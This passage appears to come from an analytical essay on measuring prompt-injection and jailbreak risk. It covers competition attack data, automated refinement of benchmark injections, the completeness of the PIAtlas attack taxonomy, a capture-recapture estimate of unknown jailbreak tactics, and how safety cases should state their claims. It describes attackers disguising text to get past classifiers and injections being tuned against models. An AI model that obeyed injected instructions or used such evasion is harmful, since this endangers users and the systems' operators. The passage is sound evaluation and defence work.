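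The competition figures cover attempts whether or not they worked, and only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. The defences included classifiers that inspect the text, which gave attackers an obvious reason to disguise it. A different defence might have encouraged other tactics. The comparison also relies on one competition and pools its scenarios and levels of defence. Even so, the kinds of attack a system faces probably depend partly on how its developer defends it, so a test set chosen before the defence existed may miss the attacks that the defence encourages.

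Damianakis and Psounis also describe preliminary work in which a program was given the user's task and the attacker's goal and repeatedly refined AgentDojo's injections against recent models, including GPT-6 Sol. They report that it succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks, but they don't give the figure. They conclude that test results on a benchmark's fixed injections understate the danger.

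### Whether a list of classes is complete

Damianakis and Psounis tested whether PIAtlas's six classes are enough by comparing them with 44 earlier taxonomies and standards. Of the 1,488 categories in these schemes, 779 matched at least one PIAtlas class. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model, and none required a seventh class.

This is weaker evidence of completeness than it appears. Every injection contains an instruction, and under the rules any text that fits no other class goes into the one for manipulating instructions, so even a new kind of injection can't fall outside the six classes. The researchers call the six classes a working approximation and would add a seventh if, among other conditions, it worked through a part of the text that no existing class covers and appeared in at least three independent public sources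 or incidents. Requiring three sources or incidents is sensible for keeping a taxonomy tidy, but a developer who claims that nothing serious is missing needs to know about a new kind of attack before it has been reported that often.

A complete list of ways to write an injection could still miss the decisive part of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none combined more than three classes. In many of the incidents, the important trick was how the text reached the system or stayed hidden from people. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out these delivery and hiding methods.

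### Estimating how many tactics are missing

We can try to estimate the number of jailbreak tactics with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a fifth of a later catch is marked, the marked fish probably make up about a fifth of the total.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* found 2,526 clusters of tactics in one collection of chats, 3,903 in another and 5,688 in the two combined. Subtracting the combined count from the sum of the other two leaves 741 shared clusters, about 19 percent of those in the second collection. If the first collection contains 19 percent of all clusters, the total is

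2,526 × 3,903 / 741 ≈ 13,300

The 5,688 known clusters would be about 43 percent of that total, and some 7,600 would still be missing.

The subtraction is valid only if all three counts come from one clustering of the combined data. The paper's description would also fit a separate clustering for each count, in which case 741 might not be the overlap. Suppose the first collection contains two descriptions too different to share a cluster, and the second contains one that is similar to both. Clustering the collections separately gives two clusters for the first and one for the second. Clustering them together may merge all three descriptions into one cluster, because the second collection's description links the other two. The subtraction then gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 shared clusters, although the combined data has only one cluster. Anyone with the cluster assignments could check the overlap by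 counting how many of the 5,688 clusters contain tactics from both collections.

Even with the right overlap, the calculation assumes that the collections are independent, that every tactic is equally likely to turn up, and that no tactics appear or disappear between collections. The second assumption is false when some tactics are more popular than others. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tactics are popular and have a 70 percent chance of being in each collection, while the rest have a 20 percent chance. Each collection will contain about 2,500 tactics and they will share about 850, which gives an estimate of only 7,350. Users who copy prompts from one service to another also increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

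The method also assumes that we recognise repeated tactics, and mistakes here usually have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. If GPT-4 described half of the shared tactics so differently that they ended up in separate clusters, the true overlap would be 1,482 and the estimate would fall to about 6,650.

The clusters depend on the similarity threshold, which is a more basic problem. In the table, only the figures for the threshold used, 0.75, are real.

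| Threshold | First collection | Second collection | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 40 | 50 | 38 | 53 |
| 0.75 | 2,526 | 3,903 | 741 | about 13,300 |
| Much higher | 20,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 1,200,000 |

A low similarity threshold merges nearly all the attacks into a few tactics that appear in both collections, so hardly any tactics seem to be missing. A high threshold treats each new wording as a new tactic, so almost all of them seem to be missing. Because the number of tactics depends on how finely someone divides the attacks, 13,300 is an estimate of how many clusters this procedure might eventually produce, not of how many ways there are to attack a model.

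A more useful test would measure what share of the tactics in a third collection fall into known clusters, at several thresholds. If the share stayed high even when the clusters were fairly narrow, a developer could reasonably expect few unfamiliar tactics from similar users. But this measure would count all tactics equally, even though one unknown tactic that gets instructions for a weapon out of a model matters more than many that make it swear.

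### Stating the claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Attack categories can help to describe what the tests covered. For a system in the MLCommons test, a careful statement might read:

*We tested the system with 264 harmful requests, each sent plainly and then as a single text prompt transformed by 11 published attacks from seven categories. The automated judge marked x percent of the plain requests' answers and y percent of the transformed requests' answers as unsafe.*

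This statement can be true even if none of the six premises holds. It would also need the judge's error rates on comparable answers and the share of harmless requests that the system refused. To replace "11 published attacks" with "all known kinds of attack", a developer would have to supply the missing mechanisms and show that the tested attacks represent the others in their categories.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* argues that benchmarks meant to support purchasing, release decisions or reports to regulators must explain why they include or exclude each attack and hazard, and state what they don't cover. It also argues that measurements offered as evidence of safety should be falsifiable. The developer could apply the same standard to the grouping by naming, before testing, results that would count against it, such as a fix that stops only half the attacks in a class.

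A safety case can also rely less on knowing every class of attack. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly since late 2025 that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. Some defences therefore restrict what an agent can do with untrusted text, however the model behaves. If an email assistant has no way to send messages outside the company, an injection cannot make it email a document to an outsider, even if it belongs to a class nobody has described.

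That protection covers only the actions it blocks, and the same assistant might still delete the document. It is also harder to set up against jailbreaks, because the harm is often in the answer itself. A filter that checks answers instead of prompts can work without recognising the strategy, but it must still recognise harmful answers, including those the jailbreak has told the model to disguise.
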